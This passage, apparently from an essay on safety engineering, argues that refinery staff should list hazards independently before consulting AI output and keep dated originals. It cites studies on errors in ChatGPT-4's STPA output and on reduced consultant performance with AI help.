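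The argument for working separately holds despite these problems because it depends more on the order of the work than on the exact percentages. Siddique cites two studies that give it some empirical support. In one, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 produced for an STPA. In the other, a field experiment with 758 consultants, AI help reduced performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. Neither result shows how many hazards a reviewer of an AI draft would overlook at a refinery.

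Using AI to help with the wording carries less risk. ONR used AI to improve the drafting of its proposed principles, with human oversight. Someone still has to check that a shortened sentence hasn't lost a condition.

The planner, a technician and a safety engineer could each list the pump adviser's hazards before seeing any AI output, then combine their lists and ask a language model for gaps. The refinery should keep the dated originals, because Siddique points out that a thorough analysis and a lightly edited AI draft can look identical. The outside engineer can use the originals to see who found which hazard and whether anyone looked beyond the AI's list. A general model might well suggest worn bearings and stuck valves, but it is less likely to suggest that the adviser had taken over the shutdown tests unless somebody at the refinery had given it that information.
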